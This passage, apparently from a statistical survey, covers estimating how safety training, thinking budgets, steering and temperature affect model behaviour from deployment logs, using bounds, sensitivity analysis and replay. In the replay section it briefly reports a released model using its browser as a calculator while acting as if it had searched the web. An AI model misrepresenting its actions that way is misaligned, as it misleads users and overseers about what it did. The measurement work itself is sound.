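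Adding prompts barely reduces the standard error. With only 500 prompts per model, it would rise from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but reducing it to 0.5 would take 100 models. Estimates of the difference between two strengths are even less precise. If ten of the models had light safety training and ten had heavy, a 95% interval for the difference would extend about 4.7 points in each direction. A bootstrap has to resample whole models, with all their prompts, and its intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a few models.

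### How much identically trained models differ

The 5 points are realistic, at least for small models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 models the same safety training. They used 25 mixtures of pretraining data, three base models per mixture, and two safety-training runs per base model, which differed only in the order of the examples. They measured how often each model failed to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safety training.

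The data mixture contributed a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the base model 2.7 and the order of the examples 2.1. Their combined standard deviation is about 4.9 points, none of it due to the amount of safety training. Randomness in the sampled answers contributed 0.15 points. Even if every model uses the same data mixture, a standard error of 1 point requires about 12 base models.

Other studies have found large differences between training runs that used the same recipe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model produced harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the random seed. The error bars in most evaluations leave out this variation and cover only sampling variance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance.

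An average over runs may also describe a model that almost never occurs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports repeated training of a small classifier on 2,000 examples, with only the seed changing. The runs fell into a good group and a bad group, with almost none near the mean between them. A developer who will release one model needs to know how often a recipe fails as well as its average result.

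### Measures of strength that disagree

An analyst could measure the strength of safety training by the number of safety examples, their share of the training data, or the number of epochs (passes through the data). The analyst could also use the penalty coefficient, which is the weight that the training objective puts on avoiding harmful answers. These measures can rank the same models differently.

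*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased the harmful prompts behind its refusal examples from 50 to 465 but kept the number of general examples fixed. This cut the general examples' share of the data from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, nearly doubled. Restoring the share removed most of the increase in over-refusal. These were quick checks on 34 prompts, but an analyst who recorded only the number of harmful prompts would have missed the effect of the general examples' share.

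The number of examples also doesn't reflect what they contain. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on several versions of 2,048 safety examples. The model answered 16% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, after training on bare refusals such as "I can't help with that". It answered 70% when the training examples explained the danger without the refusal phrase.

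More training steps can raise or lower over-refusal. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models on refusals alone, and within 30 steps all five refused more than 80% of harmless prompts. But when 70% of the data was helpful answers, one model's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 39.9% at checkpoint 50 to 19.5% at checkpoint 200.

Some measures also change together. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) varied the number of training pairs from 100 to 63,094 under a fixed recipe, so a larger dataset also meant more computation. According to the paper, this doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Penalty coefficients are hard to compare between developers because the effect of a given value depends on the scale of the rest of the objective. The best measure is usually the quantity the developer plans to change, with the others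 held fixed or recorded.

### Confounders, checkpoints and release standards

A newer model often has a better base model, a revised training recipe and more safety training than its predecessor. As with the bundled updates discussed earlier, any of these changes could explain a fall in failures, and a sample of 20 models is too small to adjust for them all. If a developer adds safety training with every release, no two of its models have the same release date but different safety-training strengths, so positivity fails.

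Models from one developer also tend to behave alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of released models, found that refusal and compliance varied less within model families than between them, even across several generations. Twenty models from four families may therefore provide much less information than 20 unrelated ones.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are not independent observations when they come from the same run. The model at epoch 5 starts from the weights at epoch 4, and both share a base model, a dataset and a seed. If a run's failure rate is 5 points too high throughout, averaging 12 of its checkpoints leaves the error at 5 points, but treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points.

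A checkpoint can also differ from a model whose training was meant to stop at that point. Many training recipes gradually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to almost zero by the end. A checkpoint from epoch 4 of a 12-epoch run is therefore taken while updates are still large, whereas a planned 4-epoch run would have finished with tiny ones.

Developers don't knowingly release models that fail their safety standards, so those models are also missing from deployment logs. Suppose that lightly trained models fail 20% of the time on average and heavily trained ones 10%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that developers release only models with failure rates below 15%. About 16% of the lightly trained models would be released, with an average failure rate of 12.4%. The released heavily trained models would average 8.6%, so the difference in the logs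 would be 3.8 points, although the true effect is 10.

More logs of released models can't correct this bias, because the lightly trained models that reach users are unusually safe for their level of training. The bias remains even at training strengths that appear in the logs. Developers could reduce it by including the test results of models they decided not to release.

### Experiments that vary safety training

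Controlled studies avoid these problems by training several models from the same starting point. In these studies, outcomes can change sharply as safety training increases. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political persuasion. By epoch 4, the model's rate of unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks had fallen from 0.2626 to 0.0014, while over-refusal on XSTest had risen from 0.02 to 0.74.

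Further training changed little, with averages over two runs of 0.0021 and 0.70 at epoch 12. Changing the data mix had a much larger effect. With a slightly different set of refusals and about 5,000 harmless requests that the model had answered itself, the epoch-12 averages were 0.2056 and 0.03. That model still refused 76% of the political requests, compared with 9% before training, but most of the broader safety gain was gone. Two seeds per recipe are too few to measure the variation between runs, and over-refusal differed by up to 8 points between the two seeds.

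Fine-tuning of any kind can change a model's behavior, so it helps to have a control. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared safety training on difficult adversarial prompts with a control that used the same amount of computation. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the adversarial data raised refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks by about 60 points. That was at least six times the control's effect, so most of the increase came from the safety data.

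Kim and Kim varied the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 for four base models and three types of response, which makes 48 combinations. This table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered after training on bare refusals:

| Base model | 256 examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
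| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The share fell by an average of 17 points between 256 and 2,048 examples, but by 32 points for Llama and only 10 for Gemma. If we treat the four base models as a sample of similar models, the 95% interval for the average fall is about 1 to 33 points. Treating the 1,000 answers at each size as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 13 to 21 points.

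The grid is less informative about safety itself, because all four models already complied with at most 5% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark after 256 examples of this type. It also can't separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the training data. The general data stayed at 1,024 examples, so adding safety examples also raised their share, from 20% to 67%.

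Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, varied the number of safety examples and the number of harmless examples designed to look dangerous. With safety examples alone, increasing their number from 600 to 1,800 reduced unsafe answers from 2.75% to 0.70%, while over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. They then combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 harmless ones. Adding 600 harmless examples to 1,200 safety examples cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 4.0% and raised unsafe answers from 0.85% to 1.45%. The number of safety examples stayed at 1,200, so that number alone could not have predicted either change.

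More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three models on math problems. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. In some cases, a larger share of safety data made attacks more successful, so a curve fitted to part of the range could have the wrong slope elsewhere.

### Hiding part of a grid

An analyst can use such grids to test the estimators from earlier sections by hiding some of the results, estimating them from the rest, and comparing the estimates with the hidden results.

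If release standards had removed the models with 600 and 800 examples from the safety-only results of Li and colleagues, a straight line through the remaining five would predict an unsafe rate of 1.1% at 600. A power curve, which bends upward at low values, would predict 1.3%. The actual rate was 2.75%. As with hard requests at small thinking budgets, the steep part of the curve was hard to predict from the well-supported part. The feasible curve would use the rate at 1,000 examples, 1.0%, which is correct for that amount but doesn't estimate the rate at 600.

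We can use Kim and Kim's table to test predictions that include the base model as a covariate. We hide each model's result at 2,048 examples in turn and predict it by fitting the other 15 values, assuming that extra examples have the same effect on every base model. The fit predicts that Llama will answer 28% of the harmless prompts, but it answered 16%. The errors for Mistral, Gemma and Qwen are 2, 7 and 3 points. The smaller errors could be due to chance, since the test has 250 prompts, but Llama's error arises mainly because its curve is steeper than the others.

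A fuller test would add the confounding that makes deployment logs difficult:

1. Train models at every combination of strength and base model, with several seeds each.
2. Write a rule that makes some combinations more likely to enter an artificial log, such as heavier safety training for newer base models and a maximum failure rate for release.
3. Draw many logs with this rule, and apply g-computation and the weighted, trimmed and feasible curves to each.
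4. Compare every estimate with its own target and with the standard curve, both of which the full grid supplies.

Running the estimators without the base model's identity would also show how much an unrecorded confounder matters. Nobody appears to have tried this with safety training. The published grids are too small for a convincing test because they contain few base models and rarely repeat a combination with enough seeds. In Li and colleagues' combined grid, the rates of unsafe answers range from 1.05% to 1.95%, and most of the differences are small enough to be noise.

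### Regressions across released models

Released models are much cheaper to study because someone else has already trained them. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. On average, the models' responses violated medical ethics 54.4% of the time. They regressed the violation rate on model size and release date for 45 open-weight models from four families. The rate was 10.5 percentage points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 15.4) for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of size, and 13.0 points lower (8.5 to 17.6) for each standard deviation increase in release date.

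They also analyzed the 12,150 individual responses, with a term that let responses from the same model resemble each other. This did not strengthen the evidence, as we should expect when each model is effectively one observation. The estimate for release date was 5.0 standard errors from zero, compared with 5.6 in the analysis of 45 models.

But the regression contains no measure of safety training. Later models may be safer because developers gave them stronger safety training, because the models understand instructions better, or both. After adjustment for size and date, the models' rates still had a standard deviation of about 15 points, three times the figure in our example. Nakao and Takemoto estimated that none of this variation came from model family, but they caution that four families are too few to be sure.

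Differences between developers can also hide a trade-off. Across all 72 models, violations and over-refusal were almost unrelated (correlation −0.10). But the correlation was −0.89 within the seven Claude models and −0.82 within the seven Gemini models. In both families, versions with fewer ethics violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Differences in safety-training strength could produce this pattern, but so could other changes between versions.

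Pairs of related models offer a better comparison. Nakao and Takemoto matched 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found no clear effect of medical fine-tuning. Violations were 3.4 points lower on average, but only half of the pairs improved. Comparing each released model with its own base model would also remove differences in pretraining, but it would measure the effect of everything the developer did after pretraining. To isolate safety training, we would need to know how much each developer used. Kim and Kim found that Mistral's released 7B model complied with 69% of AdvBench's harmful requests and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 7%, but they could not explain the difference because neither company had disclosed its full training process.

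## Bounds for unsupported settings and unrecorded confounders

When the logs don't support a setting, we can still use them to rule out some values for its effect. This approach, called partial identification, gives a range instead of a single estimate, and stronger assumptions make the range narrower. We start with requests that lack support, assuming that the log records every confounder, and then drop that assumption.

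### The limits of the outcome

A success rate must be between 0 and 1. At a budget of 2 in the invented log, the easy requests contribute 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 to the average success rate, and the hard requests contribute between 0 and 0.40. The average therefore lies between 0.54 and 0.94.

The width of this range, 0.40, equals the non-overlap ratio at that budget. This holds for any outcome between 0 and 1, so a plot of the ratio also shows how much the answer could vary. An outcome without a natural maximum, such as how long a user keeps chatting, has no upper bound until the analyst sets one.

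Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, developed this idea for treatments with two levels. They estimate outcomes where support is adequate and assume the best and worst possible outcomes elsewhere. Loosening the definition of adequate support narrows the bounds but makes the estimates rely on rarer observations. Their confidence intervals stay valid even if the analyst tries several definitions and reports the narrowest interval.

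Such bounds can settle a question if the effect is large and few units lack support. They can't in the invented log, where cutting every budget from 4 to 2 could change average success by anything from −0.21 to +0.19.

### Smoothness and monotonicity

We can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how quickly the success rate changes with the budget. The lowest supported budget for hard requests is 3.06 thousand tokens, where they succeed 48.2% of the time. If their success rate changes by at most 10 percentage points per thousand tokens, it would differ by at most 10.6 points at a budget of 2 thousand tokens, putting it between 37.6% and 58.8%. The overall success rate would then be between 69% and 78%.

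Another option is to assume monotonicity, meaning that a larger budget never lowers success. Under this assumption, hard requests succeed at most 48.2% of the time at a budget of 2.

| Assumption about hard requests below a budget of 3.06 | Average success at a budget of 2 | Contains the true 0.572? |
|---|---|---|
| Success is between 0 and 1 | 0.54 to 0.94 | Yes |
| Success never falls as the budget rises | 0.54 to 0.73 | Yes |
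| Success changes by at most 0.4 per thousand tokens | 0.56 to 0.90 | Yes |
| Success never falls, and changes by at most 0.4 per thousand tokens | 0.56 to 0.73 | Yes |
| Success changes by at most 0.1 per thousand tokens | 0.69 to 0.78 | No |
| Success follows the fitted straight line | 0.716 | No |

The limit of 0.1 excludes the true value, even though it is more than twice the 0.04 per thousand tokens that hard requests gain over the supported range. This happens because success drops ten times as fast below a budget of 3.

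Assuming monotonicity works better here, and it lets the feasible curve serve as a bound. At a target of 2, the curve's value of 0.73 is the upper bound, since both keep hard requests at 3.06. Above the supported range, the curve is a lower bound. At a budget of 8, for example, monotonicity puts average success between 0.81 and 0.87. But monotonicity assumes that cutting budgets can't improve success, so the bounds can only show how much cutting them might reduce it.

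*Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (2025) uses monotonicity to construct confidence intervals for the treatment effect curve, but still requires positivity to interpret that curve causally.

### How much smoothness a conclusion needs

Since nobody knows the right limit, an analyst can raise it until a conclusion fails. Suppose an operator wants to claim that at least 65% of requests would succeed at a budget of 2. The lower bound stays above 0.65 until the limit reaches about 0.20 per thousand tokens. The operator can report this limit with the claim so that readers can judge whether a steeper change is plausible.

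Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, built a method on this idea for treatments with two levels. They assume a limit on how quickly outcomes change between units with different covariates, rather than between different settings. For a router, that would mean using moderately difficult requests at a budget of 2 to learn about hard requests at the same budget. They calculate a 97.5% interval for the supported units' contribution and another for the rest, then add the corresponding endpoints to get a 95% interval for all units.

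They also use the supported data to choose reasonable limits. They fit an outcome model to that data, measure how steeply it changes between pairs of units, and use a high percentile of those slopes as the limit. In one simulation, the 80th percentile gave a limit of about 5 and the 95th gave about 14. The larger limit produced wider intervals that reliably contained the true contribution of the unsupported units.

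This calibration fails if the curve becomes steeper outside the supported range. In the invented log, the success rate for hard requests falls by an average of 0.38 per thousand tokens between 3.06 and 2 thousand, and only 57% of all requests would succeed. A limit of 0.20 is five times the slope for hard requests in the supported range, but it is still too low and wrongly makes the operator's claim look safe.

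### Borrowing slopes from other requests

A stronger assumption can recover the whole curve without positivity. Zhang, Chen and Giessing (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition*, estimate how steeply outcomes change at each setting, using only units observed near it. They then add up those changes to reach settings that some units never had:

1. Fit a flexible outcome model and estimate its slope with respect to the setting, for covariates that occur near each setting s.
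2. Average those slopes over the units observed near s. Call the result θ̂(s).
3. For each unit, start from its observed outcome Y and add the area under θ̂ between its own setting A and the target a. If the target is lower than A, subtract the area instead.
4. Average the results over all n units:

m̂(a) = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ + ∫ θ̂(s) ds], with each integral running from Aᵢ to a.

The key assumption is that the average slope among units observed at s equals the average slope in the whole population. The average observed outcome must also equal the average of the true curve at the observed settings. Both conditions hold under an additive model,

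Y^a = m(a) + η(L) + ε,

where the covariates raise or lower a unit's outcome by the same amount at every setting. The term η(L) averages zero over the population, and ε is random noise. If easy and hard requests had curves of the same shape, the many easy requests at a budget of 2 would reveal the slope for hard ones too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated units whose confounder largely determined their exposure. Ordinary g-computation was unstable where support was missing, while their estimator followed the true curve. They also applied it to air pollution and deaths from cardiovascular disease. People in the same small area may all have nearly the same exposure to pollution.

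The invented log violates the assumption because the budget's effect depends on difficulty. At a budget of 2, the slope is 0.40 per thousand tokens for hard requests and zero for easy ones, so the population average is 0.16. But 98% of the requests logged at that budget are easy, so the average slope among all requests logged there is 0.009. At a budget of 8, where nearly all logged requests are hard, the estimated slope is 0.039 and the population average is 0.016.

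Even with unlimited data, we calculate that the method would give these results:

| Budget (thousand tokens) | Integrated slopes | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.748 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.812 |

The estimate is slightly wrong even at a budget of 4, which every request supports, because it adds up incorrect slopes from other budgets. G-computation would be correct at that budget.

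Zhang and colleagues allow interactions only if they average out among the units observed at each setting. Interactions with difficulty do not, because difficulty helps determine the budget. Additivity is also doubtful for success rates in general, since a request that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

The choice of estimator matters even if additivity holds, because the usual weighting and doubly robust estimators are still inconsistent without positivity (*Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments*, 2025).

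### The shapes of measured curves

Experiments on AI settings can show which of these assumptions are realistic. Monotonicity is often plausible for thinking effort, but the coding-agent results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dipped at intermediate settings. The effects of steering strength can be much less predictable.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen 3.5 model toward five traits in 50 simulated agent tasks. The curves had three shapes:

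- **A rise followed by a collapse.** Steering toward autonomy raised the average number of tool calls, other than requests for the user's help, from 0.30 to 2.10 at a strength of 2. The effect was similar at 3, but above 5 the model made no tool calls in any task.
- **A change of direction.** Steering toward tool use raised the share of tasks with no tool calls from 38% to 58% at a strength of 2. At 3, that share fell to 26%.
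- **A steady decline.** Steering toward persistence or risk-taking made the model ask for help less often, but it didn't take other actions instead.

Each curve covers only a few strengths, with 50 tasks at each, so its exact shape is uncertain. But someone who saw tool use only up to a strength of 2 would have predicted the wrong direction at 3. Yap also found that the shape couldn't be inferred from the size of the adjustment or from how well the adjustment predicted the trait.

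Refusal curves provide a direct test of smoothness bounds. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered models along 11 activation directions associated with different kinds of refusal. In Llama-3-8B, over-refusal was 26% without steering, between 30% and 34% at a strength of 1, and between 70% and 100% at a strength of 2.5.

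We can hide the results at strength 2.5 and bound them from the rest. For each direction, we assume the rate changes with strength no faster than its steepest change between neighboring strengths up to 1. The actual rate at 2.5 is above the upper bound for all 11 directions. For one direction based on safety refusals, the upper bound is 49% over-refusal, but the model refused every harmless prompt.

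Monotonicity fits some of these results better. In Gemma-2-9B, over-refusal never fell as the strength rose from 10 to 30, 60 and 100. For the same kind of safety direction, over-refusal rose from 25% to 59%, 99% and 100%, while refusal of harmful prompts rose only from 95% to 100%. But monotonicity failed when Joad and colleagues built steering directions for Llama from individual features of its activations. For one of these directions, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 77% as the strength rose from 1.0 to 1.2.

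For temperature, there is evidence for a different assumption, that success has a single peak. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on coding, math and questions about what people believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, success either started high at temperature zero and fell, or rose to one peak and then fell.

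If we assume that success has a single peak as temperature varies, we can sometimes bound it on one side of the observed temperatures. If success on a question is 60% at a temperature of 0.7 and 50% at 1.0, the peak must be below 1.0, so success at 1.3 is at most 50%. But we can't bound success at 0.3, because the peak could be above or below 0.7. If all the data come from a temperature of 1.0, as nearly all of WildChat's do, the assumption gives no bound at 0.3.

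The assumption also applies to individual questions, and Orly and colleagues found that these peak at different temperatures. The average can have two peaks if half of the questions do best at a temperature of 0.2 and the other half at 1.2. These differences also violate additivity. Smoothness can fail near a temperature of zero, because some questions go from certain failure to a high success rate with only a little randomness.

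### When the log lacks a confounder

Unrecorded reasons for users' choices can bias even the well-supported part of the curve.

*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Junzhe Zhang, 2026) gives an example of two systems that produce identical data, although a setting of 0 gives the best average outcome in one and the worst in the other. Even an infinite log couldn't distinguish them, because the confounder is unrecorded.

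Without any assumption about the unrecorded confounder, we can learn very little from a log about how a continuous setting affects outcomes. We observe outcomes at a given value only for the requests that received exactly that value, and they are a negligible share of the total. A sensitivity model narrows the bounds by limiting how strongly the confounder can influence the setting.

Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments*, extend two such models from treatments with two levels. Suppose that u and v are two values of an unrecorded factor, such as frustrated and calm users. For budgets of 8 and 4, one of the models limits this ratio:

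[g(8 | L, u) / g(4 | L, u)] ÷ [g(8 | L, v) / g(4 | L, v)]

The ratio must lie between 1/Γ and Γ. If frustrated users choose a budget of 8 three times as often as a budget of 4, and calm users with similar requests choose 8 twice as often as 4, the ratio is 1.5. A Γ of 1 means the unrecorded factor doesn't affect the choice between those budgets. The other model compares frustrated users with all users who have the same recorded covariates.

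The limit Γ can differ for each pair of settings, which makes sense for budgets because frustration may hardly affect the choice between 4 and 4.1 but strongly affect the choice between 4 and 8. One simple option is to let Γ grow exponentially with the distance between the two settings.

### How much confounding would overturn a conclusion

For a yes-or-no outcome, these bounds have a simple formula. If requests that received some other budget had received 8 instead, their odds of success could have been anywhere from 1/Γ to Γ times the odds among similar requests logged at 8.

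In the invented log, hard requests succeed 52% of the time at a budget of 4 and 68% at 8, so the odds are 1.08 and 2.13. Suppose we didn't know that the router chooses at random within each difficulty class, and used the same Γ for every pair of budgets. At Γ = 1.4, the highest possible rate at 4 and the lowest possible rate at 8 are both about 60%, so the conclusion that 8 is better holds for any smaller Γ. It might also hold for some larger Γ, because this calculation combines separate worst cases that may not be able to occur together.

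The value 1.4 is small compared with the same ratio for difficulty, a recorded confounder. For budgets of 8 and 4, that ratio between hard and easy requests is about 207. An unrecorded factor far weaker than difficulty could therefore explain the apparent gain, so an operator should not treat the gain as established if users chose the budgets. Γ would be 1 by design if the operator assigned budgets at random.

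Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen recount an early use of the same reasoning. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded cause would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, and they judged such a strong confounder implausible.

An operator can report the result in the same way, by stating the smallest Γ at which the bounds include zero effect, what that Γ means for users' choices, and how it compares with recorded confounders. The calculation should include sampling uncertainty, because a log may be too small to establish the effect even without hidden confounding.

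Operators considering a small shift can use the bounds derived in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) for the average effect of a very small increase in each unit's current setting.

Reports of Γ also need to define it. In *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026), Γ limits a ratio of average outcomes rather than a ratio of choices. Its value depends on where the outcome scale starts, so results are comparable only when their scales start at the same point. Recoding successes as failures can also change this ratio. For example, success rates of 0.95 and 0.90 have a ratio of 1.06, but the corresponding failure rates, 0.05 and 0.10, differ by a factor of 2.

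### When both problems occur

A larger Γ can't make up for missing support. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen require positivity because their method adjusts the outcomes logged at the target setting.

Junzhe Zhang avoids this requirement by assuming limits on two rates of change. The first is how quickly a group's average outcome changes as its setting changes. The second is how quickly the average outcome under one fixed setting changes across groups with different logged settings. Estimating an unsupported outcome can require extrapolating both to another setting and to another group, so the two uncertainties add.

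Suppose we want to estimate how often hard requests logged at a budget of 6 thousand tokens would succeed at 2 thousand. The nearest evidence is the 48.2% success rate of hard requests logged at 3.06 thousand. Suppose also that unrecorded differences between two groups can change success rates by at most 0.05 for each thousand tokens between their logged budgets. The two groups' success rates could then differ by up to 0.147 even if both received 3.06 thousand tokens. Under the earlier limit of 0.1 per thousand tokens, lowering the budget from 3.06 to 2 thousand could change the success rate by up to another 0.106. The total uncertainty is 0.253 in each direction.

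At a budget of 2, the average success rate over all hard requests could be anywhere from about 23% to 74%. Many easy requests have that budget, but hidden confounding still makes their success rate uncertain, with a range of about 83% to 96%. Combining the two groups gives an overall range of 59% to 87%, compared with 69% to 78% when we assumed no hidden confounding. The true rate of 57.2% is below even the wider range because the limit of 0.1 is still wrong.

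If logged success for similar requests changes faster than the sum of the two limits, at least one limit must be too small. But slow changes in the supported range can't prove that the limits hold outside it. Zhang's bounds always contained the true answer in simulations where it was known, but an operator has to choose the limits without knowing the answer.

It is therefore useful to report how much more smoothness a conclusion needs when there may be hidden confounding. Without hidden confounding, the claim that at least 65% of requests would succeed at a budget of 2 holds even if the success rate can change by up to about 0.20 per thousand tokens. If unrecorded differences can add 0.05 per thousand tokens, the claim holds only for changes of up to about 0.05 per thousand tokens.

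## Filling the gaps by replay and small randomized experiments

Bounds show how much a log leaves uncertain, and narrowing them usually takes new data. An operator who has stored a request can get new data by replay, which means rerunning a model on stored inputs at settings the analyst chooses, such as budgets of 2, 4 and 8. A doctor can't do the same with efavirenz, because a child can't have two concentrations of the drug at once.

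Replay provides outcomes at settings the router never tried by rerunning logged requests at those settings. It also removes confounding from the choice of setting, because the reasons for the original choice don't affect the new one. If we reran 400 hard requests from the invented log at a budget of 2, about 32 would succeed, whereas the fitted line predicts 176.

### When replay is enough

Replay can show how the setting affects outcomes if the analyst has everything the model originally received (including the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results), the same version of the model, and an automatic grader, such as a set of code tests. The analyst can then rerun each request at any setting and observe the outcome, though the model's answers vary randomly between runs. With a fixed number of reruns, it is better to rerun many requests once each than a few requests many times,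 because requests differ.

The analyst still has to choose which settings to run. If we replayed the hard requests only at budgets of 2 and 4 and drew a straight line between the results, we would estimate a success rate of 0.30 at a budget of 3, but the true rate is 0.48. A sensible approach is to start with a coarse grid and add settings between neighbors whose results differ most.

OpenAI has tested replay against what happened later in production. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took stored ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these responses with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was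 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that rates would not change from the previous model did about as well overall. For behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, replay predicted better than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

The worst forecast was of how often a model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own traffic and compared the result with production. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

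An operator can run the same check before trying any new setting. Replaying the invented log at its original budgets should give a success rate of about 0.78. If it gives 0.70, the replay environment differs from the live service in some way.

Replay is less reliable when tools have changed since the original request, because a web search or database may now return different results. It also can't show how the rest of a conversation would have gone, because the stored user messages respond to the old answers. If the provider has retired the model, a replay on its successor measures only the setting's effect on the successor.

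Replay also can't show how people react. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a steered model every weekday for four weeks. The study randomly assigned each person one of five steering strengths, from cold and formal to very warm and sociable. Engagement ratings were highest at a moderate strength. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A grader could have measured the warmth of replayed answers, but not how people's reactions to that warmth would change over a month.

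### Adding a small randomized experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis show how to combine replay with a limited amount of human feedback. They consider a choice among models and use three sources of data:

- **The log** is large, but users chose the models, so its ratings are confounded.
- **The experiment** is small. It assigns models at random and records how users rate the answers.
- **The simulator** replays any model on any stored input. It produces answers without ratings.

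Let L be the stored input, A the model, M the answer and Y the outcome, such as a rating between 0 and 1. An unrecorded user state U, such as frustration, may affect both A and Y. The model affects the outcome only through the answer. The method then needs five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns A at random.
2. Replay produces answers with the same distribution as the live system, and only answers of kinds that the experiment could also produce for that input.
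3. The log and the experiment measure the same outcome. For a given input, answer and user state, the outcome doesn't depend on which source the data came from or on whether someone assigned the model.
4. Once the input and the model are fixed, the user's state has no effect on the answer. This limits the method to single answers from a system without hidden memory.
5. The experiment's inputs represent the population of interest.

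Let r(L, M) be the average outcome in the experiment for input L and answer M. The theorem states that

E(Y^a | L) = E[r(L, M)], with M drawn by replaying L on model a.

Averaging over inputs gives E(Y^a). The proof has four steps:

1. Random assignment makes U independent of A for a given input. By assumption 4, the answer carries no further information about U. Users who received different answers to the same input are therefore alike, so r(L, M) is free of self-selection.
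2. By assumption 3, the same r(L, M) applies if everyone gets model a.
3. By assumption 2, replay supplies the right distribution of answers for model a. Averaging r(L, M) over those answers gives the expected outcome for that input.
4. By assumption 5, averaging over the experiment's inputs gives the expected outcome for the population.

The proof does not use the log. Logged data can make the estimate of r(L, M) more precise, but no amount of it can replace the experiment.

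### Six ways to use the log

In practice the analyst has to estimate r(L, M) from few ratings. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems. An AI judge had scored every summary, so they could build artificial logs and experiments and check each method's recommendations. They measured regret, which is the score lost by using the recommended system for each article instead of the best one. The table covers 48 combinations of data size, confounding and scoring rule:

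| Method | How it uses the log | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling (CVCI) | Fits log and experiment together, with weights chosen by testing on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | Ignores the experiment | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | Ignores the log | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded correction | Starts from the log's predictions and corrects them with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
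| Pooled correction (CVCI-Residual) | Starts from the log's predictions and fits the remaining error on both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learned features (Representation-EXP) | Uses the log only to find a compact description of the answers | 5.62 | 77.6% |

With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, regret was 0.0128 for pooling and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. These differences may be partly noise, because the experiment-only method's regret with 20 ratings was 0.0170 in runs with a small log and 0.0140 in runs with a large one, even though the method ignores the log.

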